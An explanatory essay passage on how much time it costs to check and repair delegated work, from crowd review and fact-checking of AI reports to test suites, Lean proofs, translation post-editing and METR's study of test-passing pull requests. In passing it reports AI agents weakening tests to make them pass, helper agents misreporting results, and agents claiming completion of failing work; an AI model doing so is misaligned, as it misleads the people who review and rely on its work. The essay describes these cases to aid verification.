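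The amount a first reviewer changed in a list was a poor predictor of how much a second reviewer would change. Among 39,180 lists that went through both reviews, the researchers compared the 20% that changed most in the first with the 20% that changed most in the second. Only about a quarter of the lists in one group were also in the other, when chance alone would give a fifth. The second reviewers may have been more skilled or noticed different kinds of error, or the first reviewers may sometimes have stopped paying attention. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right, but light correction doesn't prove that a document had few errors.

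### Managers and feedback

The company also promoted one of the best reviewers to manage Argonaut's workers. The manager sent 5 to 10 emails a day about particular mistakes and answered another 10 to 20. Every worker received advice at least once a month. The manager earned the highest hourly wage in the crowd, but Haas and colleagues don't report that wage or how many hours the manager worked.

Building the hierarchy took time too. New workers spent several days studying a guide, had to pass a quiz, and then had every task reviewed for four weeks. At first, one company employee reviewed the work of about 20 contractors. As good workers became reviewers, the employee checked only the reviewers, and eventually the manager took over most of the communication. Company staff still hired workers and ended contracts.

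*MobileWorks* (Kulkarni, Gutheim and colleagues, 2012) describes a platform that did some of this management for its customers. It found workers with the right expertise and sent them the work, whereas Mechanical Turk left tasks on an open market until somebody took them. Workers also managed one another. The platform aimed to finish each job within a set time, which would have helped a writer whose technical paragraph the crowd still hadn't finished after eight hours.

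A platform that relies on its workers to review each other needs to know which workers do good work. In a two-week experiment with 300 Mechanical Turk workers, *Crowd Guilds* found that workers' ratings of each other predicted who would do accurate work significantly better than the usual measure, the share of a worker's past results that requesters had accepted.

Review can also teach workers to do better next time. Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues tested this in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* by paying people $1.50 to write reviews of six products they owned. One group received no feedback, and another rated their own reviews against a checklist. In the third group, a member of the research team assessed each review while the worker wrote the next one, and the worker read the ratings and comments afterwards. An expert scored the reviews from 1 to 9 without knowing which group they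 came from.

Reviews without feedback averaged 5.69, those with outside feedback 6.01 and those with self-assessment 6.35. Both kinds of feedback raised scores significantly, but the difference between them could be due to chance. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the checklist, which costs the requester nothing once it is written. People who received outside feedback revised 57% of their reviews, compared with 25% for those who assessed themselves.

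Some of the improvement may have come from weaker workers leaving. The drop-out rate was 47% without feedback, 61% with outside feedback and 78% with self-assessment. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from learning. When other crowd workers scored the reviews, their scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Workers rated their own reviews 1.8 points higher than the expert did, so self-assessment could not replace checking.

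This experiment gives an unusually clear idea of what outside assessment costs. The researcher who assessed the reviews in all three groups spent about 60 hours on it over seven days, which may include some time waiting for reviews to arrive. That is around four minutes for each of the 881 unplagiarised reviews, compared with the six minutes or so a worker took to write one. At the $10 to $15 an hour that Dow and colleagues quote for freelance writers, the assessor's time would have cost $600 to $900, while the reviews cost about $220. The team later paid a copy editor $80 for 380 assessments. This lowered the price to 21 cents each, still nearly as much as the 25 cents a worker earned for writing a review.

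Crowd workers could assess a review for two cents in about a minute, but the copy editor's scores agreed more closely with the expert's. A requester who chooses the cheapest assessment may still have to read everything.

### Expert teams and their leads

Some systems also reduce checking by recruiting skilled professionals whom the designers trust to work with minimal oversight, as Feldman and McInnis note. Flash teams of hired experts take this approach, but the requester still has to change the plan when it turns out to be wrong.

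Flash organisations also try to delegate that job. Khan and colleagues describe them as arranging hired workers in a hierarchy of roles, much like a film crew. People who have never met can work together because they understand each other's roles, and the organisation can add teams or change roles during the project. Valentine and colleagues used the method in 2017 to produce an app that let ambulance crews report injuries on the way to hospital, a storytelling card game with its own app, and a web portal for managing client workshops.

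These are much more ambitious than a 700-word article, and a fixed list of microtasks probably couldn't have produced them. But the three projects tested whether the method could work at all, so they don't show whether it took less of the requester's time than managing the experts directly would have.

Some freelancers already provide this kind of management without a special system. Khan and colleagues cite research on highly rated workers who accept complex jobs, pass parts to others, and explain how to do them. The requester deals with one person, whose price includes the management. But if the freelancer checks the parts badly, the requester may not know that several people wrote them.

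### What the requester still has to read

Soylent's workers were cheap, but the writer still had to check their work. Shortened text appeared beside the original with the edits in red, and the writer used a slider to choose how much to cut. Corrections came with an explanation and a menu of alternatives. These features should make checking faster, but Bernstein and colleagues didn't time anyone using them. They call it an open question whether the writer's gain in productivity justifies the expense.

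A rough calculation shows how much the savings depend on the missing figure, the time a writer would need to shorten the text by hand. Suppose an 87-word paragraph would take three minutes. Reading the original and the shortened version at 250 words a minute takes about 39 seconds. If one in five of the crowd's edits is still ungrammatical and each repair takes half a minute, repairs to two edits add an average of 12 seconds. The writer saves about two minutes and pays $1.41, or about $40 per hour saved. But a writer who could shorten the paragraph in one minute saves only about nine seconds.

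Feldman and McInnis suggest one reason these measurements are so rare. They distinguish the client, who receives the text, from the designer, who builds the system, and observe that in many research prototypes the same person fills both roles. A researcher testing whether a crowd can write a decent paragraph has little reason to measure how long a busy client takes to read it.

Outside review reduces repair time by lowering the share of defective drafts, but checking time stays the same as long as the requester reads the whole draft. In the earlier example, a repair takes 20 minutes and the requester catches 90% of defects. If review cuts the share of defective drafts from 30% to 20%, as voting did for Soylent's shortenings, average repair time falls from 5.4 minutes to 3.6. Saving 1.8 minutes per draft is hardly worth arranging a vote. To save more, the requester has to trust the reviewers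 enough to skip some of the reading, and accept that they may miss more defects.

Argonaut's company was able to stop reading most of the work. It had about 60,000 similar lists to learn from, and a wrong price on one menu didn't make the next menu wrong. Someone who commissions a single report would have to train the reviewers on that report, and would probably finish reading it long before the four-week trial ended.

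## Checking a long output from an AI system

A requester who gets a 30-page report from an AI system rarely has a team of trained reviewers to send it to, so they check it themselves or ask a specialist. Reading 12,000 words takes about 50 minutes. A careful check takes much longer, because it involves more than reading:

1. Decide what to check. The checker marks the statements that could be wrong and would matter if they were.
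2. Find evidence. For each marked statement, the checker opens the cited source, or looks for one if the draft doesn't give any.
3. Look for omissions. The checker works out what the report should contain and whether it does.
4. Test consistency. The checker compares figures, definitions and conclusions across sections.
5. Stop. At some point the checker decides that the draft is good enough to use, or bad enough to send back.

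Even experienced readers overlook many claims when they list what to check. *FactReview* (2026) presents a program that reviews scientific papers and compares it with ten master's and PhD students who had reviewed papers before. For each of 36 papers, three students read the paper and listed its claims. On average, a student listed 68.3% of the claims in the final inventory, which combined the students' lists with the program's. Of the claims they listed, the students marked 53.6% "Unverified".

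Evidence is harder to find for some errors than for others. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) sort the mistakes in AI research reports by the stage at which they arise. When collecting material, a system may cite a paper that doesn't exist. When analysing it, the system may misread a source or swap cause and effect. When generalising, it may drop a qualifier and apply a finding about one group to everybody. A quick search will show that a paper doesn't exist, but only a close reading of the source will show that a qualifier is missing.

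Omissions are harder still to catch, because nothing in the draft points to them. A brief on three companies can be correct in every line and still leave out a product recall that one of them disclosed in its filing. The checker needs a list of expected contents that doesn't come from the draft. A requester who knows the subject can write this list before opening the draft, so that the draft's structure doesn't influence it.

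Contradictions between sections, such as the earlier one between calendar and financial years, show up only when somebody reads the whole text.

Feigh (2026) points out that verification, the last step, lacks the recognisable end that writing has. A writer can see that the final section is finished, but a checker who has found nothing wrong for an hour may have a sound report or may have missed the errors. Suppose four of a report's 200 claims are wrong. If the checker examines 40 claims at random, there is a 41% chance that the sample will include none of the wrong ones. If the checker examines 100, the chance falls to 6%. Both figures assume that the checker recognises every error they look at.

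### What claim-by-claim checking costs

Researchers study checking by splitting a long text into separate claims and judging each one. *FActScore* (Min and colleagues, 2023) did this with short AI-written biographies, which cost about $4 each for people to check. *LongEval* (Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that people's scores for long summaries varied less when they judged small units instead of the whole text. SAFE, a program from 2024, replaced the human checkers with a language model and web searches, at a cost of about 19 cents per answer. These early methods suited simple facts, such as where someone was born.

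Claims in a research report take more work to check. Huang's team recruited PhD-level specialists and asked each to propose six research questions in a field where they had published as first author. AI systems wrote a report on each question, and each specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The specialists then checked about 40 claims per report, which the researchers had selected for importance and risk of error. A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers. The specialists knew some items were tests and that full payment depended on passing them.

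The specialists got 60.8% of the 143 tests right. Of these tests, 120 were sentences with an error the researchers had planted, so the specialists caught between 53% and 73% of the errors, depending on how many of the 23 true sentences they judged correctly. Even an expert's check of a research report may therefore find far fewer than the 90% of defects assumed in the earlier repair example. Planted errors could be harder to spot than natural ones, but the researchers modelled these on mistakes they had seen AI systems make.

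Experts spent over 400 hours in total checking 944 claims from 20 reports, or about 20 hours per report. About two-thirds of that time went on the first check, at roughly 17 minutes per claim, and the rest went on rechecking disputed claims.

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) gives a lower figure, about six minutes per fact. Its experts compared AI-written conclusions about health with published reviews of the evidence, so they already had the documents they needed. The time it takes to find evidence probably accounts for much of the difference.

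A 30-page report could easily contain 200 claims worth checking. Checking them all would take 20 hours at six minutes each, or 57 hours at 17 minutes each. Many requesters could write the report in that time. Few people check this thoroughly. Reviewers in GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, spent an average of 109 minutes on each piece of work. The outcome therefore depends mostly on which claims the requester chooses to check. A requester with two hours can check perhaps 10 to 20, and should choose the ones that a decision depends on.

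### Whether two checkers agree

If a second checker would reach a different verdict, the requester is partly paying for the first one's opinion. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of claims on which two checkers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the health study, two experts agreed on 69% of the facts in the AI's conclusions. They would have agreed on about 36% by chance, so kappa was only 0.52.

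Two other studies asked their checkers different questions. *DEER* (2025), a test of AI systems that write expert reports, had two people decide whether a cited document supported a claim. *NewsBench* (2026) had experts judge the claims in AI-written news reports and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is also perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| What the checkers decided | Study | Agreement |
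|---|---|---|
| Whether the cited document supports the claim | *DEER* | Kappa 0.80 |
| Whether the AI's conclusion includes a fact from the published one | *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* | 83% |
| Whether the published review supports a fact in the AI's conclusion | *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* | 69%, kappa 0.52 |
| Whether a claim in a news report is factual | *NewsBench* | Alpha 0.39 |

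The studies used different texts and labels, so their numbers are only loosely comparable. The pattern still makes sense, because people agree more when the question is narrow and the evidence is in front of them. The second row shows that checkers can be fairly consistent about omissions if they have a list of what should be there.

*NewsBench* included the claim that most states openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could agree on what every government had said and still disagree about whether that amounts to "most states". A requester can avoid some of these disagreements by asking at the start for precise claims, such as "at least 97 of the 193 members have said so", which are harder to write but much easier to check.

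Guidance and discussion help experts agree somewhat. Agreement on the facts in the AI's health conclusions rose from 64% to 72% after the experts talked through their disagreements. But in *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts judged the same claims using the same abstracts, and their agreement was still low after several rounds of improvements to the task. For claims like these, a requester who gets a second opinion may learn only that the question is open.

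### Two papers that failed without being false

A report can be useless even if every claim in it passes a check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results as they would a conference submission.

One question was whether an AI model's personality can be separated into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm that sounds when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors for each question. They did all of the engineering, searched the literature, fixed faults on the rented machines, ran hundreds of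 experiments and produced complete papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1, both clear rejections.

To reach these verdicts, the authors had to examine:

- Whether the conclusions followed from the experiments. The agent tested several signals inside the model, found that none worked as an alarm, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example".
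- The choice of data. The agent also proposed a simpler alarm, which beat existing methods on artificially altered data. On real data its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and the paper didn't compare it with those methods there.
- The measurements. The personality paper trained a model on text typical of a trait, then judged the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa, who reviewed this paper, pointed out that this could be circular.
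- Earlier research. Nguyen recognised the simpler alarm as either one published method or part of another.
- Whether the paper described a single method. The main text and an appendix gave different rules for when the alarm should sound, so Nguyen couldn't tell which of the published methods it was.

Only the last of these is a contradiction that a careful outsider could find from the text alone. Most of the individual statements in the papers were apparently true, so a fact-checker working through them would probably have found little to object to. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught all five before the final draft. Nguyen praised the alarm paper's account of its limitations.

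Kirgis's team says that reviewing at this depth takes experts days, which is one reason they tested only two papers. The reviewers had also already spent months on the same questions. A requester who delegates a question because they don't know the answer lacks that background, and would take longer to notice the same faults or would miss them.

The agent's writing made its work harder to check. Africa found the prose dense and so heavily hedged that it obscured what the agent had done, even after the researchers had asked for a more readable version. When every sentence has a caveat, the reader has to work out which caveats matter.

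Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Reviewers also disagree about papers written by people. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests by the conference NeurIPS, in which two committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of submissions. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, examine ten common criteria for judging papers and conclude that reviewers can reliably check only one, complete reporting, at the time of the decision. Reviewers can partly check technical soundness, but originality and importance have no settled answer yet. A borderline paper might therefore have fared better with other reviewers, but these two weren't borderline, and the agents' own reviewing program never accepted either.

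### Links to sources

A link takes the checker straight to the document behind a claim, which removes much of the searching. People also agree more on the results of checking with links than with any other aid, judging by the kappa of 0.80 in *DEER*. Invented sources are the easiest errors to catch this way, if somebody opens the links. In 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion with fabricated citations, and according to Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), opposing lawyers caught them, not the firm's own review.

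Checking a cited figure requires opening the link and reading the text around the number. If the three-company brief gives a year-to-date total instead of the quarterly one, a checker who searches the filing for the number will find it, and will notice the mistake only by also reading the column heading. Sometimes the checker can't read the source at all because it is behind a paywall or the page has moved.

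The checker may also confirm that a source supports a claim when the source itself is wrong. Huang and colleagues give outdated, disputed and cherry-picked sources as examples. If nine trials found that a treatment doesn't work and one found that it does, a report can accurately cite only the positive trial and still mislead its reader. To catch this, the checker has to search for evidence that the report doesn't cite.

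The most important claims may have no link to a source. A report's conclusion usually draws on several documents, none of which states it, so the checker has to read them together and judge whether the conclusion follows. The claim that no signal inside the model could work was one such conclusion.

Some tools deliberately slow the reader down. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024) describes research in which adding friction to the review of AI-written text raised accuracy without making the review significantly longer. Report-viewing software could prompt the reader to open the sources for the main figures before approving the text. This should help the reader find errors that are visible in the sources, but not evidence the report left out.

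### Summaries in layers

A reader who can't get through a long text may want a summary they can trace back to it. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that OpenAI researchers built to produce such summaries of whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. A person could judge any summary by reading only the passage or summaries it was made from.

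Suppose a 100,000-word book is summarized in layers of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 words. To check one statement in the 100-word summary, a reader goes through the 1,000-word layer, finds the relevant 100 words, and reads the 1,000 words they summarize in the 10,000-word layer. The reader then finds the relevant 100 words there and reads the 1,000 words of the book that they summarize. That is 3,000 words in total, which takes 12 minutes at 250 words a minute, compared with nearly seven hours for the whole book.

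Layered summaries save reading only for spot checks. Verifying every summary means reading the whole book and all of the layers, about 111,000 words in total, which is more than the book alone. The layers do make it possible to divide that reading among several people.

Spot checks of this kind are good at finding statements that the lower layers don't support, but poor at finding omissions. If the model leaves a detail out of the first layer, the detail is missing from every layer above, and a reader who starts at the top has no reason to look for it. The model may also have had no reason to keep the detail, if a remark in chapter two becomes important only in chapter thirty. The same can happen in a business report if an early summary drops a footnote about a change in accounting rules. A person therefore still has to read some passages of the original text, chosen without relying on the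 summaries.

### Critiques by a second model

A second AI model can quickly and cheaply read the draft and list objections. *FactReview* puts the average cost of its review program at $3.20 per paper, or $14.40 when the program also runs one of the paper's experiments. The program found 77.2% of the confirmed problems that student reviewers had reported. The students also checked the problems that only the program had raised, and accepted 84.6% of its judgements.

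A second model that gives a verdict on each claim can accept false claims or reject true ones. Huang and colleagues tested several programs on their set of checked claims, using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The third column below is estimated from their published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Program | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it caught (estimate) | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
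| SAFE | 41% | 80% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 99% | 25% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 88% | 78% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 89% | 58% | $0.21 |

SAFE looks for short passages that support a claim, and usually rejects the claim if it can't find any. It caught most of the unsupported claims but also rejected more than half of the supported ones, which a person would then have to check. Its accuracy was 55.9%. About 60% of the claims were supported, so a program that answered "supported" every time would have done slightly better. GPT-Researcher made the opposite mistake of accepting claims when it found something on roughly the same topic.

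DeepFact-Eval, the team's own program, did best. It reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about details. Checking a report with 200 claims would cost $232, or $42 if the program checked ten claims at a time. Checking in groups lowered overall accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%. Huang's team describes this loss as minor, but nearly all of it was in catching bad claims, and the cheaper version missed about twice as many. The test probably also favours DeepFact-Eval, because the specialists had revised their verdicts after reading its arguments. Newer models should do better, and switching to GPT-5 raised DeepFact-Eval's accuracy to 87.2%.

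Specialists who read an AI agent's arguments made better decisions than either did alone. After their first check, the specialists reviewed the claims on which the agent disagreed with them and decided whose evidence was stronger. On 40 of the 143 hidden tests, the agent was right and the specialist had been wrong, and specialists changed their answer on 32 of them. On another 23, the agent was wrong and the specialist had been right, and specialists kept their answer on 19. Their accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, while the agent alone would have scored about 73%. Two more rounds with stronger agents raised it to 90.9%.

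Judging a disputed claim took a little over half as long as checking one from scratch. The specialists had seen these claims before, which must have saved some time, and no comparison group took a second look without the agent's arguments. But the improvement is large enough that the arguments probably helped a lot. A requester who copies the method should do their own check first, as the specialists did, because a reader who sees the critique first may check only the parts it discusses.

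On 16 of the tests, the specialist and the agent were both wrong, and none of these errors were corrected in the first round. A procedure that examines only disagreements cannot find errors the two share.

A requester with three conflicting critiques of a whole paper still has to know the subject well enough to decide which one to believe. The AI reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues provided noticed many of the faults that the human authors later raised, including the hand-picked personality traits, but they listed these among many minor complaints. The agents treated all the complaints as similarly important, and they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, as they needed to. One of the outside reviewing tools was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts.

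### Test suites

Code, unlike most prose, can be checked with a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Once the suite exists, anyone can rerun it after each change, which takes almost no working time.

The AI-assisted port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, came to 535,496 lines in July 2026. At 400 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review, one person would need about 1,340 hours, or more than 33 working weeks, to read it. Reading alone is therefore an impractical way to check so much code. A port, which rewrites an existing program for a different language or system, is unusually suitable for testing because the old program already shows what the new one should do. Developers can run both on the same input and compare the results. They can also reuse tests that people wrote before the port existed,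 since the port's mistakes can't have influenced them.

New features have no old version to compare with, and often the same agent writes both the code and the tests. If a requester asks for a discount on orders "over $100" and the agent takes this to include orders of exactly $100, it may write a test that expects the discount at $100. The test then passes even though both it and the code are wrong. Somebody has to compare the tests with the original request, which takes less time than reading all the code but still requires knowing what the request meant.

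*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who sees passing tests and a short list of changes but can't tell from the record whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters. Before relying on a pass, the reviewer needs to know that the tests ran on the right version of the code and that they would have failed if the code were wrong. The reviewer can check the second point by deliberately breaking the code and rerunning the tests. The reviewer should also look for changes to the tests, because an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it.

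An agent's statement that it has finished is poor evidence that its work is correct. Jarmak reports on 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 coding tasks. One model always submitted work, but only 44% of it passed an independent test.

Even a good test suite covers only the cases somebody thought of. A person still has to read the parts where a failure the tests miss would do serious harm, such as code that handles passwords or payments, and judge whether other developers can maintain the rest. In software companies, AI reviewers now do some of this reading too.

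Tests can cover small parts of a written report. A script can confirm that a table's columns add up, that percentages match the counts they come from, and that every figure in the summary also appears in the body. These checks are worth running because arithmetic is tedious to check by hand, but they don't show whether the figures were right to begin with.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics allows a stronger check than running examples. In a language such as Lean, an author can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a program to verify every step. A checked proof shows that a rule holds for every number, not just the thousand in a test suite. The reader doesn't have to follow the proof, so its length hardly matters to them.

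In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many had Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. A mathematician has to check those results line by line, and one false step can invalidate everything after it. If each manuscript took a specialist two days, checking 100 would take 200 working days, and each would need a specialist in its field.

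When a manuscript comes with a Lean proof, Lean confirms that the formal theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but a person still has to decide whether that theorem means the same as the one in the text. Small differences are easy to miss. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, because they include no negative numbers, so a formula that looks like ordinary subtraction may mean something else. An author can also add an assumption that is never true, and then the theorem holds only because it never applies. The reader therefore has to check the definitions, the assumptions and any steps that the author told Lean to accept without proof. These might fill only two pages out of fifty, but checking them takes someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean.

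A formal proof doesn't show whether the theorem is new or worth knowing. To judge that, a mathematician has to search the literature and understand what others in the field have been trying to prove, as Nguyen did when he recognised the agent's alarm.

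## Correcting a draft or doing the work again

Once a check has turned up a defect, the requester can edit the draft, ask for another one, or write the piece alone. Lijo counts all three as repair time, R. Which of them is cheapest depends on four things:

- E, the time the requester would need to correct the draft by hand
- A, the requester's time for another attempt, which includes explaining the problem, any time lost in waiting, and checking the new draft
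- p, the chance that the new draft passes
- H, the unaided time

Editing beats writing the piece alone when E is smaller than H. The time already spent on the draft shouldn't affect this choice, because the requester can't get it back. Call the cheaper of the two F, for fallback. Another attempt costs A minutes whatever happens, and if it fails, the requester still has to pay for the fallback. On average it costs A + (1 − p) × F, which is less than F when:

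A < p × F

Suppose the requester could correct the draft in 20 minutes. If another attempt would take 6 minutes, asking again saves time on average when the new draft has a better than 30% chance of passing. If another attempt would take 25 minutes, correcting the draft is faster even if the new one is certain to pass. According to Lijo's summary, the speed estimates for OpenAI's GDPval test use a simpler rule, in which an expert redoes whatever fails.

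Checking takes up most of the time needed for another attempt at a long report. A requester who spends two hours checking 30 pages and finds a wrong revenue figure can perhaps correct it, and everything based on it, in 20 minutes. A completely new draft would need another two-hour check, because the model may have changed things that were right before. Asking for a new version of one section keeps the check short. With code that has a good test suite, rerunning the tests is so quick that several new attempts may take less time than one correction by hand.

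Writing the piece alone makes sense when the draft's whole approach is wrong. The AI agents whose research papers failed review kept adding caveats when they needed to start again. A requester can make the same mistake by correcting one sentence at a time. Starting again may take less than the original H, because the requester has already read some of the sources and can keep any tables or references that passed the check.

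Requesters can easily overestimate p. Suppose an AI system passes 90% of the time on easy tasks and 30% of the time on hard ones, and a requester sends it equal numbers of both without knowing which is which. Overall, 60% of its first drafts pass. But seven in eight failures come from hard tasks, so after one failure, a fresh draft of the same task has only about a 38% chance of passing.

Feedback can make another attempt more likely to succeed, as it improved the work of crowd writers who reviewed products. If a draft failed because nobody told the system to use calendar years, one sentence of feedback may be enough. But if the requester can't explain the problem without writing most of the answer, they may as well edit the text themselves.

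### How translators measure correction

Translation has the longest record of timing this kind of work. Translators call it post-editing: a machine translates a text and a person corrects the result. Researchers distinguish three kinds of effort, which *Time Is Effort* (2025) reviews in order to evaluate grammar-correction tools:

- Temporal effort is the time the correction takes.
- Technical effort is the physical work of typing, deleting and moving words.
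- Cognitive effort is the thinking needed to notice a problem and decide what to do about it. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they infer it from signs such as pauses in typing.

Post-editing time usually includes both checking (V) and repair (R), because a translator finds and corrects errors in one pass.

The standard measure of technical effort is the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER). It is the smallest number of edits that would turn the machine's draft into the corrected version, divided by the number of words in the corrected version, and is usually given as a percentage. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a phrase. If the machine writes "The board met in Tuesday" and the translator changes "in" to "on", the HTER is one edit divided by five words, or 20%.

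The HTER score depends on the editor as well as the draft. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators who corrected machine translations of specialised texts had an average HTER of 8.0, while experts in language technology scored more than 10 points higher, possibly because translators follow post-editing guidelines, which generally rule out changes based only on personal preference. A requester who rewrites every sentence that isn't in their own style adds repair time without removing any defects.

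HTER also doesn't measure most of the thinking a translator does. If a translator spends five minutes deciding that a strange sentence is correct, the HTER for that sentence is zero because nothing was edited.

### Editing a translation or starting from scratch

Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025), in *Extending CREAMT*, asked four professional literary translators to translate excerpts from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* into Italian. Each translated one part from scratch and corrected AI drafts of three other parts, each by a different model. The parts rotated among the translators, so the study produced one complete translation from scratch and one corrected from each model's drafts.

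| Starting point | Total time for the four translators | HTER |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 draft | 64 minutes | 54 |
| Draft by a small Mistral model trained on literature | 87 minutes | 71 |
| No draft | 116 minutes | Not applicable |
| GPT-3.5 draft | 120 minutes | 52 |

The translators took 44% less time with GPT-4's drafts than without a draft, and the results were about as creative by the researchers' measure. GPT-3.5's drafts saved no time. According to the paper's text, translating from scratch took longest, but in its table of times, working from GPT-3.5's drafts took slightly longer. All three models are now old, and with only four translators, one slow worker on one difficult passage could change the order.

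These times may also leave out some of the reading, because the software let translators read the text before it started recording their editing time. That makes little difference for a novel, where editing takes much longer than reading, but it could reverse the result for short texts. For example, a doctor might be able to write a brief reply to a patient in 40 seconds. If the doctor instead spent about 29 seconds reading a 120-word AI draft and 15 seconds changing it, the reply would take 4 seconds longer, but a timer started at the first keystroke would show a saving of 25 seconds.

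Other studies also tend to favour editing, though not always by much. In *Machine translation for language access in government settings*, 27 professional translators put English documents into Spanish. They were significantly faster when editing machine drafts than when translating from scratch, and the finished texts were of similar quality. But in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I* (2026), trainees averaged 41 minutes when editing and 46 when translating, a difference that could be due to chance.

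*Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) is the first large-scale study of the speed of editing machine translations and of translating from scratch in real translation work. Castaldo and colleagues cite it as confirming that editing is faster, but add that the benefit shrinks considerably when the machine's drafts are poor.

Translation is probably a favourable case for editing, because the translator can check every sentence of the draft against the original text. Someone correcting a research report may have to find the evidence first.

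Editors leave serious errors uncorrected even when they can see the original text. In *Smarter edits?*, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave eight experienced professional translators machine translations of short news and medical texts from English into Dutch. The researchers had planted two critical errors in each text, such as a changed negation or a serious omission. Translators working without aids fixed only 62.5% of these errors. This contradicts the assumption in the equation for later costs that repairs are sound.

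Highlighting suspicious words raised the share of critical errors fixed to about 91%. This overstates what the software can do, because the two programs that chose what to highlight flagged only 11 and 10 of the 16 planted errors, and the researchers marked the rest by hand. The highlights saved no time on average, and three translators felt that false alarms slowed them down. When the program also suggested corrections, six of the eight thought they worked faster, but the average speed was no better than with plain editing.

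### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Developers usually submit code to a shared project as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others review before merging. The reviewers are often the project's maintainers, who are responsible for keeping it working. A change can pass every test and still need repair before they accept it.

The newest study of this problem is *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that grades solutions with automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each pull request. They would have rejected about half of the AI pull requests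 that passed the tests.

This figure is already adjusted for some arbitrariness in the maintainers' decisions. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scored 50%.

METR also estimated how long a task each model could handle by the two standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of solving problems that would take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' standards. METR considers the size of these estimates uncertain, since most of the tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths, but is confident that the tests overstated what the models could do.

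Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for a rejection: the change didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Some of these problems take much longer to fix than others. Shortening a working function may take minutes, but a wrong solution may need a new approach. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers would merge hardly rose, but many failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone. In the general terms for delegated work, q stayed about the same while R probably fell, an improvement that a pass rate doesn't show.

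METR doesn't report how long the repairs would take, but its smaller, earlier study, *Research Update* (2025), gives an estimate. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the tests in 38% of attempts. The researchers examined 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged none ready to merge.

| Defect | Share of the 11 that failed tests | Share of the 4 that passed tests |
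|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Important parts have no adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of these pull requests ready, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The projects' own developers took an average of 1.3 hours (78 minutes) to do the work themselves. By these estimates, editing the agent's code takes less time than starting again, even when the code fails its tests. But to save time overall, the requester would have to spend less than 36 minutes on specifying the task, checking the result and any waiting, or less than 52 minutes if the code passes its tests.

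METR describes its repair times as very rough. The researchers estimated them by comparing the agent's code with the version a person had already written, and someone without that version would probably take longer. Both projects also have strict standards for documentation and testing. Missing documentation might not be a defect in a script that one person will use once.

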